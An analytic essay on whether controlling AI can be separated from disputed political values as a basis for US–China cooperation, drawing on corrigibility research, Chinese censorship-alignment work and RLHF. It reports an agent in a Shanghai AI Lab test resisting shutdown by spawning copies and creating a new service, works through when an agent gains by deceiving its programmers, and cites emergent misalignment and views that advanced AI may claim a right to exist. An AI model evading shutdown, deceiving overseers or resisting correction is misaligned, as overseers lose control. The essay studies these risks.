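# Separating control of AI from disputed values as a basis for US–China cooperation

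## Two meanings of alignment and the proposal to separate them

In artificial intelligence, alignment is the work of getting a system to behave as people want it to. The word covers very different failures. For example, a model may evade an operator's order to stop and keep running, or it may describe Taiwan's politics to a user in Beijing in terms the Chinese government forbids. Chinese writers on the subject count both as failures of alignment. Washington shares Beijing's concern about the first but not the second.

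The United States and China lead the world in building advanced AI, and some people in both countries hope the two can cooperate on keeping it under human control while still disagreeing about political values. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) relays a September Reuters report that the two governments will hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

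In *Adversarial Alignment*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to fix the Taiwan failure. Working at Minzu University of China in Beijing, they built a language model whose answers on sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity were meant to match China's "mainstream values". An AI model called the Attacker writes awkward questions from a list of sensitive words that includes Taiwan. A larger model, the Actor, writes the approved reply, which on Taiwan stresses national unity. The Critic rejects replies that dodge the question or depart from the approved values. The researchers trained their own model on the resulting 64,238 examples.

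The researchers had a Chinese AI model grade each answer out of five. Answers fully in line with China's mainstream values earned five points, neutral answers earned three, answers that were false or flatly contradicted those values earned one, and evasive answers earned zero. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.10 in English, while the researchers' own model averaged 4.80 and 4.59. The scale does not measure whether anyone could stop or correct the model.

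Policy writers call the other failure loss of control. *Ahead of Beijing*, by Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), three Americans who went to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss the problem, describes AI systems "too autonomous and too capable for humans to reliably oversee and correct". Chinese experts have expressed much the same fear. In September 2025, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published guidance titled AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes the passage in which the drafters imagine AI that copies itself, seeks power and ends up "vying with humanity for control".

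Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably oversee, correct or shut down an AI system. Loss-of-control alignment is work to keep advanced AI correctable by humans and to prevent catastrophe, whatever opinions the model expresses. Content-value alignment is work to make a model's outputs express or respect a chosen set of moral or political values.

Content-value alignment happens in both countries. Yu, in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, recalls that Google had to stop its Gemini model from generating pictures of people days after launch, after the results included Chinese fighters in the Opium War wearing British redcoats. This was an American failure of content-value alignment, though no regulator had set the values Google was aiming for. Some cases are hard to classify. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is restricting content, but the purpose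 is to prevent a catastrophe, so the definitions above place it under loss-of-control alignment.

### The Chinese vocabulary

The Chinese word for alignment is *duiqi* (对齐), literally "to line things up". It often appears in the longer phrase *jiazhi duiqi* (价值对齐), "value alignment", which Chinese writers use for a very wide range of problems, from racist output to AI systems that evade shutdown. In the everyday practice of Chinese companies, it has a narrower sense. Developers must register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration before releasing it to the public in China. To pass, according to Yu, they tune their models to "core socialist values" and to Beijing's standard of political correctness. Filters for forbidden keywords, including some related to Taiwan, then catch what the training missed.

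The core socialist values are twelve values that the Chinese Communist Party officially adopted in 2012, including prosperity, democracy, harmony, the rule of law and patriotism. The Diplomat (2025) points out that such an abstract list gives engineers little to train a model on, so regulators have had to add detail through technical standards. Those standards turn the values into prohibitions, such as a ban on undermining national unity.

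*Kekong* (可控) means controllable, and it is the term closest to what Western researchers mean when they discuss loss of control. It usually appears alongside other terms. Jiang reports that Hong Yanqing, a Beijing law and cybersecurity scholar, explained that the new framework should keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". The framework's appendix of principles for trustworthy AI lists ultimate human control and value alignment side by side. This could mean that the drafters see them as two separate things, or that they want both together.

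The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) causes the most trouble. English distinguishes safety, which is protection from accidents and general harm, from security, which is protection from an adversary. Chinese has one word for both, as Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* notes, and in official usage *anquan* also includes political security, the protection of the Party's rule. When large Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024, the English version translated the word as "safety and security". Some Western analysts saw the pledge as evidence of a shared view of catastrophic risk. Alex Colville, in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), thinks they read too much into it, since ten of the seventeen signatories had also contributed to a testing standard whose list of safety risks begins with violations of core socialist values. Zhipu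 AI, which regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, offers a chatbot that told Colville "there is no such thing as a 'democratization process' in Taiwan". Colville still favours talks on catastrophic risk. But an American who proposes cooperation on AI safety and a Chinese official who accepts cooperation on AI *anquan* may have agreed to different things.

### The separation thesis

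The separation thesis is the claim that one can separate loss-of-control alignment from content-value alignment well enough for rivals to cooperate on loss-of-control alignment. The argument for it has four premises.

1. The two aims differ in concept. A model can obey every order to stop and hold any view at all about Taiwan, and a model with impeccable views about Taiwan can be impossible to stop.
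2. One can tell the techniques apart. The methods that keep a model correctable are not simply the methods that make it repeat a political line.
3. Both governments want loss-of-control alignment for their own reasons, and neither has to adopt the other's values in order to want it.
4. Each country can cooperate on it without helping the other side's content control or the other side's AI capabilities.

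The claim about concepts looks easy to defend, and the Minzu University scale is a fair illustration of it, but it depends on defining "correctable" without relying on anyone's values. The claim about techniques is a matter of engineering. An obvious reason to doubt it is that Gao and colleagues trained their model with standard methods, namely further pre-training, instruction tuning and adversarial examples.

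The record on shared interest is better. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects public statements from the two countries and finds senior technical officials and policymakers in both who acknowledge extreme risks from advanced AI. The Chinese statements also include worries about content that could "overthrow the Socialist System", which have no American counterpart. Such statements are easy to make, and motive is a stronger reason to think the interest is shared. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control. A government that cares above all about staying in power has strong reason to fear that. But they also note that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far, and they do not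 expect that to change. The passages on loss of control appear in a non-binding framework.

The second Trump administration has kept up American interest in AI safety in a reduced form, with little patience for work on bias, privacy and misinformation. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* observes that the administration narrowed official safety work to cybersecurity and alignment, where people recognise that catastrophic harm might occur. This narrowing suits the separation thesis, because much of what the administration dropped was the part of the agenda most entangled with values.

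The premise about cooperating without helping contains two worries that people often confuse. The first is dual use, meaning here that a technique serves both a shared safety aim and an aim the other side opposes, such as censorship. The second is competition, since a method that makes models more dependable makes them more useful to an army or an export industry as much as to a censor. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) considers the reply that Chinese researchers will sooner or later find most of the same technical secrets anyway. RAND grants that the reply has some truth, but answers that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. So a project could pass the test on content control and still fail on capabilities.

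### Who has made the case

*Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read essay *Situational Awareness*, which urged the United States to beat China to artificial general intelligence. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, argues that such a race makes sense only if someone can win it. If nobody knows how to control the resulting AI, the winner may lose along with everyone else, and a rival who sees a decisive military advantage coming may strike before it arrives. Brakel therefore argues that the West should "keep China at the table" at two then-upcoming international meetings, whose agendas included safety benchmarks, evaluations and companies' obligations. Brakel bases the case for inviting China on a distinction among these topics: "Whilst some of these issues are undoubtedly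 political, others are not." Brakel calls keeping AI under human control "as much a Chinese as a Western concern", but does not specify which agenda items are political.

Anthony De Luca-Baratta offers a more detailed plan in *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, published in The National Interest. He divides alignment into a technical aspect, which is getting AI systems to act on their programmers' intentions, and a policy aspect, which is regulation, incentives and diplomacy. On the technical side, the two countries would jointly fund an International AI Safety Institute. It would be modelled on the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which the United States and the Soviet Union founded in 1972 while on opposite sides of the Vietnam War. If that proved too ambitious, each government could fund safety research at home and the researchers could meet once a year. A treaty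 would come later, as trust grew. He writes that the plan "requires minimal trust" because it is "narrowly focused on technical alignment research", and that there would be little to steal because most alignment research appears in open journals.

Open publication answers the worry about espionage better than the worry about dual use, because it gives a method to everybody, including censors. The definition also has a gap. If technical alignment means making a system follow its programmers' intentions, then the Minzu University project is technical alignment, and good work of its kind. De Luca-Baratta has separated engineering from policy, which is different from separating control from content. His two examples of misalignment are problems of control, however: systems that satisfy the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose, and systems that learn one goal in training and pursue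 another outside it. An institute that worked only on problems like these would come closer to what the separation thesis requires.

Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, divides the field another way, by whether a failure stays inside a country's borders. Daniel Castro is vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, and the article ran in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. He treats a self-driving car crash in Shenzhen as China's problem, along with biased algorithms and deepfakes in domestic politics, whereas a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks endangers everyone. He suggests that the two countries could respond to these shared dangers by keeping a joint record of incidents, running joint red-team exercises (controlled attempts to make a model misbehave) and studying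 how to contain models whose safeguards someone has removed. None of it, Castro writes, "requires trust or political alignment". This division avoids the Taiwan question by leaving content rules to each government. But most of Castro's examples concern people misusing AI, and he hardly discusses loss of control in the strict sense.

The proposal still has advocates. Wong (2026), writing from Hong Kong in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, argues for joint risk assessment and more academic collaboration because misaligned AI could threaten all of humanity. Kelly and colleagues, who acknowledge "real differences in values and systems", told audiences in Shanghai and Beijing that cooperating on shared risks is not a concession. These are all works of advocacy, and they are most persuasive about shared interest. They mostly assume that the techniques can be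 told apart.

### Four levels of cooperation

How far the two countries need to separate control from values depends on what they want to do together, and official dialogue requires the least separation. Diplomats who compare their fears about runaway systems need to agree on what they are talking about, which takes some work with a word like *anquan*, but they don't have to share any methods. RAND similarly argues that engagement on nontechnical subjects, such as each country's framework for managing AI risk, is less likely to help Chinese AI development than technical cooperation. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. It used documents collected in April 2024, before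 the Trump administration rescinded an executive order that was central to the American half.

Shared testing requires separating measurements of control from measurements of values. Suppose testers give a model a long task, order it to stop halfway and record whether it does. An American and a Chinese laboratory can both run that test and compare scores, regardless of what the model says about Taiwan. But Chinese developers also use the term "red-teaming" for checking political answers, so the partners would have to agree on the tests item by item. They would also have to consider what each test reveals, since a good test for dangerous abilities shows how to elicit them.

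The thesis matters most for joint research on training methods, which includes De Luca-Baratta's institute. The partners would be improving developers' ability to shape a model's behaviour, and a developer who can make a model accept correction also decides what to correct. Unless techniques for control can be separated from techniques for instilling values, each improvement serves both aims. Some joint work already happens. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, on AI safety as well as on other topics, although most American safety research has no foreign co-author.

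A binding treaty would involve less sharing of techniques than joint research, because it could require every advanced system to have a working off switch without obliging either party to teach the other how to build one. But its wording would matter far more. If the text promised AI *anquan*, Beijing could count the removal of forbidden answers about Taiwan as compliance, or treat an American model's answers as a breach. Each side would also want to check that the other was complying, and an inspector who examines a model closely enough to confirm that its operators can stop it may learn a good deal more about it.

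A July essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" as probably out of reach for now. It recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks at home for its own national security, whatever the other does. This approach requires very little separation of control from disputed values. China could keep pursuing control and political content in a single programme, and the United States would still benefit if the control part worked.

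## The conceptual argument: can control be defined without choosing values?

The first premise of the separation thesis, that control and content are different aims, holds only if someone can define a controllable system without first choosing a set of values. Two definitions from the technical literature seem to meet this condition.

### Definitions that leave the values blank

The first is intent alignment, a term from the American AI researcher Paul Christiano. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he applied it to any AI that is "trying to do what we want it to do". He had proposed the same definition in 2018 and meant it to be narrow. It concerns what the system is trying to do, so an assistant that misunderstands a request and fetches the wrong file still counts as aligned. It also leaves open which things are worth wanting, so the operator could be a liberal newspaper or a Party censor.

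Like De Luca-Baratta's idea of technical alignment, intent alignment is neutral between governments but covers much more than control. The Minzu University model could meet both definitions.

Corrigibility is narrower. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use the word for a system that cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. They require at least four things of it:

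1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

No moral or political value appears on the list. Getting an agent to behave this way while it pursues a goal is hard, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the agent off. Soares and colleagues study the problem with an imaginary shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If they leave it alone, the agent's score comes from *U*<sub>N</sub>, the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want. If they press it, the score comes from *U*<sub>S</sub>, which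 rewards shutting down.

An agent's incentive to manipulate its programmers depends on how large its reward for shutting down is. Suppose the task is worth 10, shutting down is worth 2, and there is a one-half chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. An agent that leaves them alone expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Now suppose it can deceive them, which lowers the value of the task to 9 and cuts the chance of a press to one in ten. It then expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it does better by deceiving them. If the programmers raise the shutdown reward to 30, the agent instead has an incentive to provoke a shutdown. Leaving them alone yields 20, but misbehaving yields 27.9 if it raises the chance of a press to nine in ten and also lowers the value of the task to 9. Setting the shutdown reward at 10, equal to the task, removes both incentives, because honest behaviour then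 yields 10, deception 9.1 and provocation 9.9.

The sums are the same whatever task earns the 10, whether curing malaria or promoting national unity. This is good evidence that one can at least state the problem of control without mentioning values. But matching the rewards did not solve the whole problem, and in 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no proposal that met all their requirements.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), by the Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Aran Nayebi, gives a complete formal solution for a version of the button problem called the off-switch game. The agent has five separate scores in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and, last, doing its task. Nayebi describes corrigibility as a "universally neutral" safety target. Nayebi also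 proves that corrigibility and benefit to humans are logically independent, since a policy can obey the switch and leave people worse off, or resist it and leave them better off.

In Nayebi's game, the agent's messages go to the human who can switch it off, so the truthfulness score covers only what the agent tells that person. A system could be completely honest with them and still tell everyone else whatever its operator wanted. The score could be a problem for Beijing if it covered everything a chatbot told the public. It ranks above the task, and a rule about political content would normally be part of the task, so truthfulness would override any official position that was false.

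*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes the most extreme version, in which corrigibility is a model's only goal. The paper includes short stories to teach a model what this means. In one story, the principal (the person the agent answers to) orders a pamphlet claiming that Hollywood invented the Holocaust. The agent refuses and offers accurate history instead. Potham and Harms mark the refusal as a failure because the agent is pursuing something other than its principal's power to correct it.

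So control can be defined without choosing values, but a machine built to that definition would write Holocaust denial on request. As protections, Potham and Harms call for certifying the "ethical grounding" of principals and for technical limits on some harmful actions, whatever the principal commands. Choosing those limits would require value judgments.

### Why the two parts may not come apart

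*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which Iason Gabriel wrote at DeepMind, divides alignment into a technical question and a normative one. The technical question is how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and the normative question is which values to encode. Gabriel then considers the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical part first and load whatever values they like later. A joint US–China programme on alignment methods would rest on something close to this thesis, with each country loading its own values.

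Gabriel doubts the simple thesis because the method may favour some values over others. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward over time. Utilitarianism, the view that people should produce the greatest total happiness, has much the same structure. A right does not fit this structure because it is a limit that no total may override, and it may be hard to guarantee that an agent built to optimise will respect one. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adds the practical point that the data for different targets differ in cost and reliability, which affects which techniques will work.

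This is a good objection to value-free engineering, but a weaker one to the separation thesis. Gabriel is discussing how to load a moral outlook into a machine, and corrigibility doesn't require one. If reinforcement learning suits some outlooks better than others, that is mostly a problem for content-value alignment. It would become a problem for cooperation if methods of control also suited one government's values better than the other's. That could happen, since a list of forbidden topics, for example, is easier to score than respect for a person's rights.

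Gabriel's discussion of intentions is more troublesome. To follow what someone intends, a system may need to understand the culture and institutions that give their words meaning. For example, an agent told to "tidy up" a server before an inspection has to judge whether that includes deleting the logs. Very fast systems will also face choices that nobody has given them instructions for, so they will need sound defaults.

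The ban on manipulation has the same problem. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them", which requires a standard for what influence is inappropriate. *The limits of corrigibility* goes further, arguing that to tell whether an AI has manipulated someone, one must compare what the person now does, believes or values with some idealised version of what they should. The AI would therefore have to work out true human values, or at least a range of acceptable ones.

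Suppose an official in Beijing asks a model whether to keep a filter on the word "Taiwan", and the model makes the best case for dropping it. An American reviewer might call this sound advice, while a Chinese regulator might call it political manipulation of an overseer. Both could still agree that the model must not say it has kept the filter on when it has turned it off. A ban on a model lying about its own conduct can be nearly free of values, but Soares and colleagues combine it in a single requirement with a ban on manipulation, which cannot be separated from them.

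A quicker objection is that control is itself a value. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) treats loss of control as a kind of value-alignment problem, to the extent that people value keeping control. That's true, but it doesn't show that the two countries can't cooperate, because Washington and Beijing both value keeping control. The separation thesis needs a definition free of disputed values, which is easier to find than one free of all values.

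### Under whose control?

Christiano's definition refers to what "we" want, which is simplest when "we" means one operator with one machine. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observe in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that most technical discussion assumes this case, which leaves open how to align a system with a society. Two rival states would have to answer that question before long, because a fully obedient system serves whoever commands it.

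Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine the consequences for AI that surpasses people at all intellectual work. They call the group whose goals the system shares the alignment target. If the target is a small group, the system's goals don't protect anyone else. If the system is also powerful enough to dominate humanity, the group can use it to do so. A misaligned system of the same power might take over to pursue its own goals, but it would be of little use to a would-be dictator, who could not rely on it to carry out a plan. Better alignment can therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover while making it more likely that people use AI to take over.

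Corrigibility may allow worse misuse than other kinds of alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish a system that matches the current goals of whoever it is aligned with from one that keeps matching those goals as they change, and they think the second allows more sophisticated misuse. A corrigible system looks much more like the second, because its programmers can alter its goals at any time.

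This danger exists outside China too. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI, and warns that one could happen even in an established democracy. One reason is that institutional leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone, whereas a coup that relies on a human army needs people willing to follow the order.

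An AI could instead be required to obey only the right people, but that means deciding who they are. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. This distinction is useful inside a company, where an organisation chart usually shows who has authority, but the United States and China disagree about who counts as legitimate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* treats the choice between principals with conflicting interests as a normative one, and describes building agents that accept legitimate correction while keeping ethical limits on misuse as an unsolved problem.

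Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the tradeoff is strict. In principle, AI could be aligned with everyone who has a moral claim, though the two governments would have to agree on how to weigh those claims. They also point out that alignment comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned well enough not to seize power itself but still be a poor tool for a person trying to seize it.

For cooperation between rivals, the useful distinction is between stopping an AI system and steering it. Someone with an off switch can end what the system is doing, but can't use the switch alone to make it plan a purge. Soares and colleagues' first requirement covers both stopping and steering, since programmers must be able to turn the system off or alter it. An American who helped China only with stopping would add less to the Party's power than one who helped with both. The distinction is imperfect,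 however, because a government with a dependable off switch will be more willing to use a powerful system, and developers who hold a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can retrain it without foreign help.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Loss-of-control alignment is also meant to prevent catastrophe, and people disagree about what counts as one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists misalignment alongside misuse and systemic risks, which include concentration of power and "value lock-in", the freezing of present moral and political views. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how lock-in might happen under an authoritarian government. The government could use AI to process vast amounts of data and identify dissenters. It could also secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones, and with such supporters it could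 last an extremely long time.

On that account, an AI system that obeyed the Chinese Communist Party perfectly and forever would be part of a catastrophe, and better controls would make it worse. Beijing could hardly sign a document that counted its own survival as a global risk, and Washington could hardly sign one that included China's concern about content that might overthrow the socialist system.

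Negotiators could reach a usable definition by striking out whatever either side rejects and keeping the rest, such as AI that escapes its operators. This would not satisfy someone who thinks permanent tyranny is about as bad as losing control to machines, because the agreement would address loss of control while possibly increasing the risk of tyranny. This is a reason to doubt that cooperation is wise, but it doesn't show that control can't be defined.

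### Zeng Yi's co-alignment

Zeng Yi, a prominent scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, doubts that control can work without shared values once AI is far more capable than people. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) begins with the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), steers a model towards outputs that people rate highly, so it depends on people's ability to judge those outputs. People could not judge the work of superintelligent systems. Some laboratories hope to use weaker AI models to supervise stronger ones, but the stronger model may learn to deceive its supervisor.

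Zeng and colleagues therefore want to combine two kinds of alignment. Under external oversight, humans make the final decision, automated tools find and correct departures from human values, and some red lines must never be crossed. Under what they call intrinsic alignment, the system develops a sense of self, learns to infer what others think and feel, and comes to care about their welfare. To explain why neither is enough alone, they use the example of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. This ability helps a machine both understand what people want and deceive them.

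The proposal goes further than most Western writing on control. Zeng and colleagues see no reason why a superintelligent system should keep to conventional human values, and they expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. Humans and AI would work out the values of a "symbiotic society" together, and humans would have to change as well. They argue that this must begin while AI is still controllable. A right to exist is hard to reconcile with an off switch, and Soares and colleagues wanted a machine that would never have a reason to object to being switched off.

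*Against Coercion* (2026) raises a similar doubt for a different reason. It describes control of sophisticated AI as a threat to destroy the AI unless it aligns with its designers' values. The threat works only if the AI values its own survival and the designers can permanently keep an advantage over it in information and physical power. Zeng and colleagues expect people to lose that advantage.

The argument is strong against containment but weaker against corrigibility. Soares and colleagues also thought it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist but can't. They compared it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They aimed to remove the incentive to resist. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes that it remains an open question whether anyone can do this in a system capable enough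 to resist. Nayebi's proof covers agents with separate, ranked scores, whereas RLHF combines every norm into a single score.

If Zeng and colleagues are right, joint research on the safety of very advanced AI would have to be research on values. But the values they discuss are mostly empathy, altruism and keeping people safe, none of which is a position on Taiwan. Their claim that control requires values does not imply that it requires the ones the two governments dispute. Some items on their list would revive the dispute, notably respect for "values, rights, and autonomy". Zeng also co-wrote a 2020 paper on cooperation across cultures, which concluded, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, that countries can make progress on AI governance without settling their philosophical differences. These are the views of one group of scientists, not a statement of Chinese policy.

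### One system, four cases

Suppose a highly capable AI agent runs the computers of a large port and also answers the staff's questions. It may or may not stop when its operators order it to. When asked about Taiwan, it may describe the island as a self-governing democracy or as an inseparable part of China. The table shows the four combinations, with entries inferred from the two governments' interests.

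| | Liberal answer on Taiwan | Party-approved answer on Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| **Stops when ordered** | Beijing fears it if Chinese users can reach it. Washington is content. | Washington fears it as a dependable tool of a rival state. Beijing is content. |
| **Keeps running** | Both governments fear it. Beijing also objects to the answers. | Both governments fear it, although its answers would pass a Chinese content check. |

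The two governments' fears overlap throughout the bottom row. A runaway agent at a port is no safer for Beijing if it gives the approved answer about Taiwan. It may even be more dangerous, since an official who tests only its answers will find nothing wrong. In the top row, each government wants roughly what the other dislikes.

The overlap in the bottom row is limited to a shared fear of failures severe enough to cross borders, such as an agent that copies itself onto computers abroad. Washington might not mind if a rival's port system jammed for a day.

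Successful work on control moves a system from the bottom row to the top row of the same column. For a model with Party-approved answers, this replaces an outcome both governments fear with one that only Washington fears. An American who thinks loss of control is by far the greater danger should accept that change. One who expects AI to make authoritarian rule permanent might reject it, and a better definition of corrigibility would not change that person's mind.

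### A narrow minimum

Defenders of the separation thesis reply that the two countries need not agree on what a good AI system is, or on who should command it. They could agree that no system may copy itself without permission, evade oversight or deceive its operators, and leave each country to decide who the operators are. Scientists from both countries have signed similar "red lines" at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers.

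Gabriel's article offers some support for this, despite doubting the simple thesis. It distinguishes a minimalist aim of avoiding unsafe outcomes from a maximalist aim of aligning AI with the best scheme of values. It also borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. For example, Washington could accept an off switch to protect its citizens, and Beijing to protect the Party. But Gabriel warns that broad words can hide disagreement. One survey of 84 documents on AI ethics found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed substantially over what those principles meant. A minimum defined by observable behaviours should hide less disagreement than one defined by words like "fairness" or *anquan*.

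Of the rules on the three behaviours, the one on copying depends least on disputed values. Companies copy their models all the time, so the rule should cover only copying "without permission", but the person who gives permission can be different in each country. An engineer in either country can check whether a model has moved itself to a machine where nobody put it.

The rule against deceiving operators also works if it covers only what a system tells them about its own conduct and plans. An operator who trained a chatbot to recite an official line about Taiwan is not deceived when it does so. The public may be deceived, but the rule doesn't protect them. Some Americans would consider that a large concession to make for an agreement.

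Evasion of oversight is the hardest of the three to define without choosing values. At the port, the company's manager might order the agent to keep working while the harbour authority orders it to stop. The agent has to disobey one of them, and whether it has evaded oversight depends on whose order counts. An American model that helps a user in China get around a censor's filter raises the same problem, because it may be obeying its developer while evading the Chinese state. The minimum works when there is a single chain of command, but when authorities disagree, as in the extreme case of a coup, it doesn't settle which one the agent should obey.

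A rough version of the minimum is enough for official dialogue. Shared tests can avoid the problem of rival authorities by naming one operator in each exercise and recording whether the system obeys that operator. The minimum is little help for joint research on training methods, because it describes how a system should behave but not how to make it behave that way. Only experiments on how training generalises can settle whether the same methods serve both aims.

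A binding agreement could refer to "the operator designated under national law" and let each state decide who that is. The treaty would then protect whoever holds power in each country from their own AI systems, but it would not protect citizens from the people who control those systems.

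## Evidence from models: do the same methods serve both aims?

The second premise of the separation thesis is that one can distinguish the techniques used for each aim. This is false for the most common kind of alignment training, because developers use the same method for both aims, with different instructions.

### Where the techniques overlap

RLHF, the training method based on human ratings, starts with a model that has already learned to predict text. The developer then takes four steps.

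1. The model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts.
2. People compare the answers and pick the ones they prefer, following the developer's guidelines.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score. If answers A and B score *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the usual formula puts the chance that a rater prefers A at 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means 88%.
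4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point, since otherwise it tends to find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

Values enter mainly at the second step. One developer's guidelines might favour the answer in which an agent admits that it deleted a file, while another's might favour the answer that calls Taiwan an inseparable part of China. The rest of the procedure can be identical, so a researcher who makes reward models more accurate helps both developers. RAND calls RLHF "directly dual use" because it can train a system towards freedom and equality or towards Party ideology.

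Training on a written set of principles has the same property. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, trains Claude on its "constitution", a statement of how Claude should behave. The researchers split the constitution into sections and had Claude invent situations in which a user wants advice on a hard problem. Claude drafted a reply to each one, then rewrote it to fit the relevant section as closely as possible, and the rewritten replies became training data. A Chinese company could run the same procedure on a Party text. The Minzu University project, with its Actor and Critic, already does something similar.

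Data filtering is just as easy to use for censorship. A laboratory can remove papers on culturing a pathogen before training its model, and a censor can remove accounts of a protest in the same way. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* cites the Chinese internet regulator's report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, during which the company Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and tightened its rules for collecting web pages. Anthropic has published a more refined method, which confines knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to separate modules that a developer can switch on or off. Presumably a developer could confine knowledge of the Tiananmen protests to a module as easily as knowledge of virology.

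Red-teaming also serves both aims, since finding prompts that make a model break a rule takes the same skill whatever the rule is. So does steering, which changes a model's behaviour by shifting its internal activity while it runs. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that Qwen3-Next-80B, a Chinese model, refused to say what young Chinese people think of their political system, but gave a balanced answer after steering, without swinging to anti-Chinese propaganda. This suggests that engineers can adjust political refusal without retraining the model, though a censor could presumably use the same method to make a model refuse more.

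Of the methods for controlling AI, those that work outside the model overlap least with methods for instilling disputed values. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, in which an agent found that an outside process was shutting down copies of its service. The agent first started more copies. When the shutdowns continued, it issued a command that created a new service from the same software. An administrator could have prevented that last step by denying the agent permission to create services. Such a limit would work regardless of what the model said about Taiwan, and it would be of little use to a censor.

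Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, falls somewhere in between. A monitor that can detect a hidden plan to evade shutdown might also detect a forbidden opinion. RAND raises a different concern, that interpretability discoveries have occasionally inspired more efficient model designs. That concern is about competition and would remain even if China had no censorship.

So two countries could work together on permissions, isolation and off switches without sharing much that helps with political control. Joint research on training is much harder to separate from political control.

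### Does political training affect control?

The two aims might interfere with each other inside a model even if rivals shared nothing. For example, training a model to give approved answers about Taiwan could change how it behaves when someone tries to stop it.

The best-known reason to expect such side effects is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in early 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant added security flaws to its code without telling the user. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions on other subjects, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent intention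 behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

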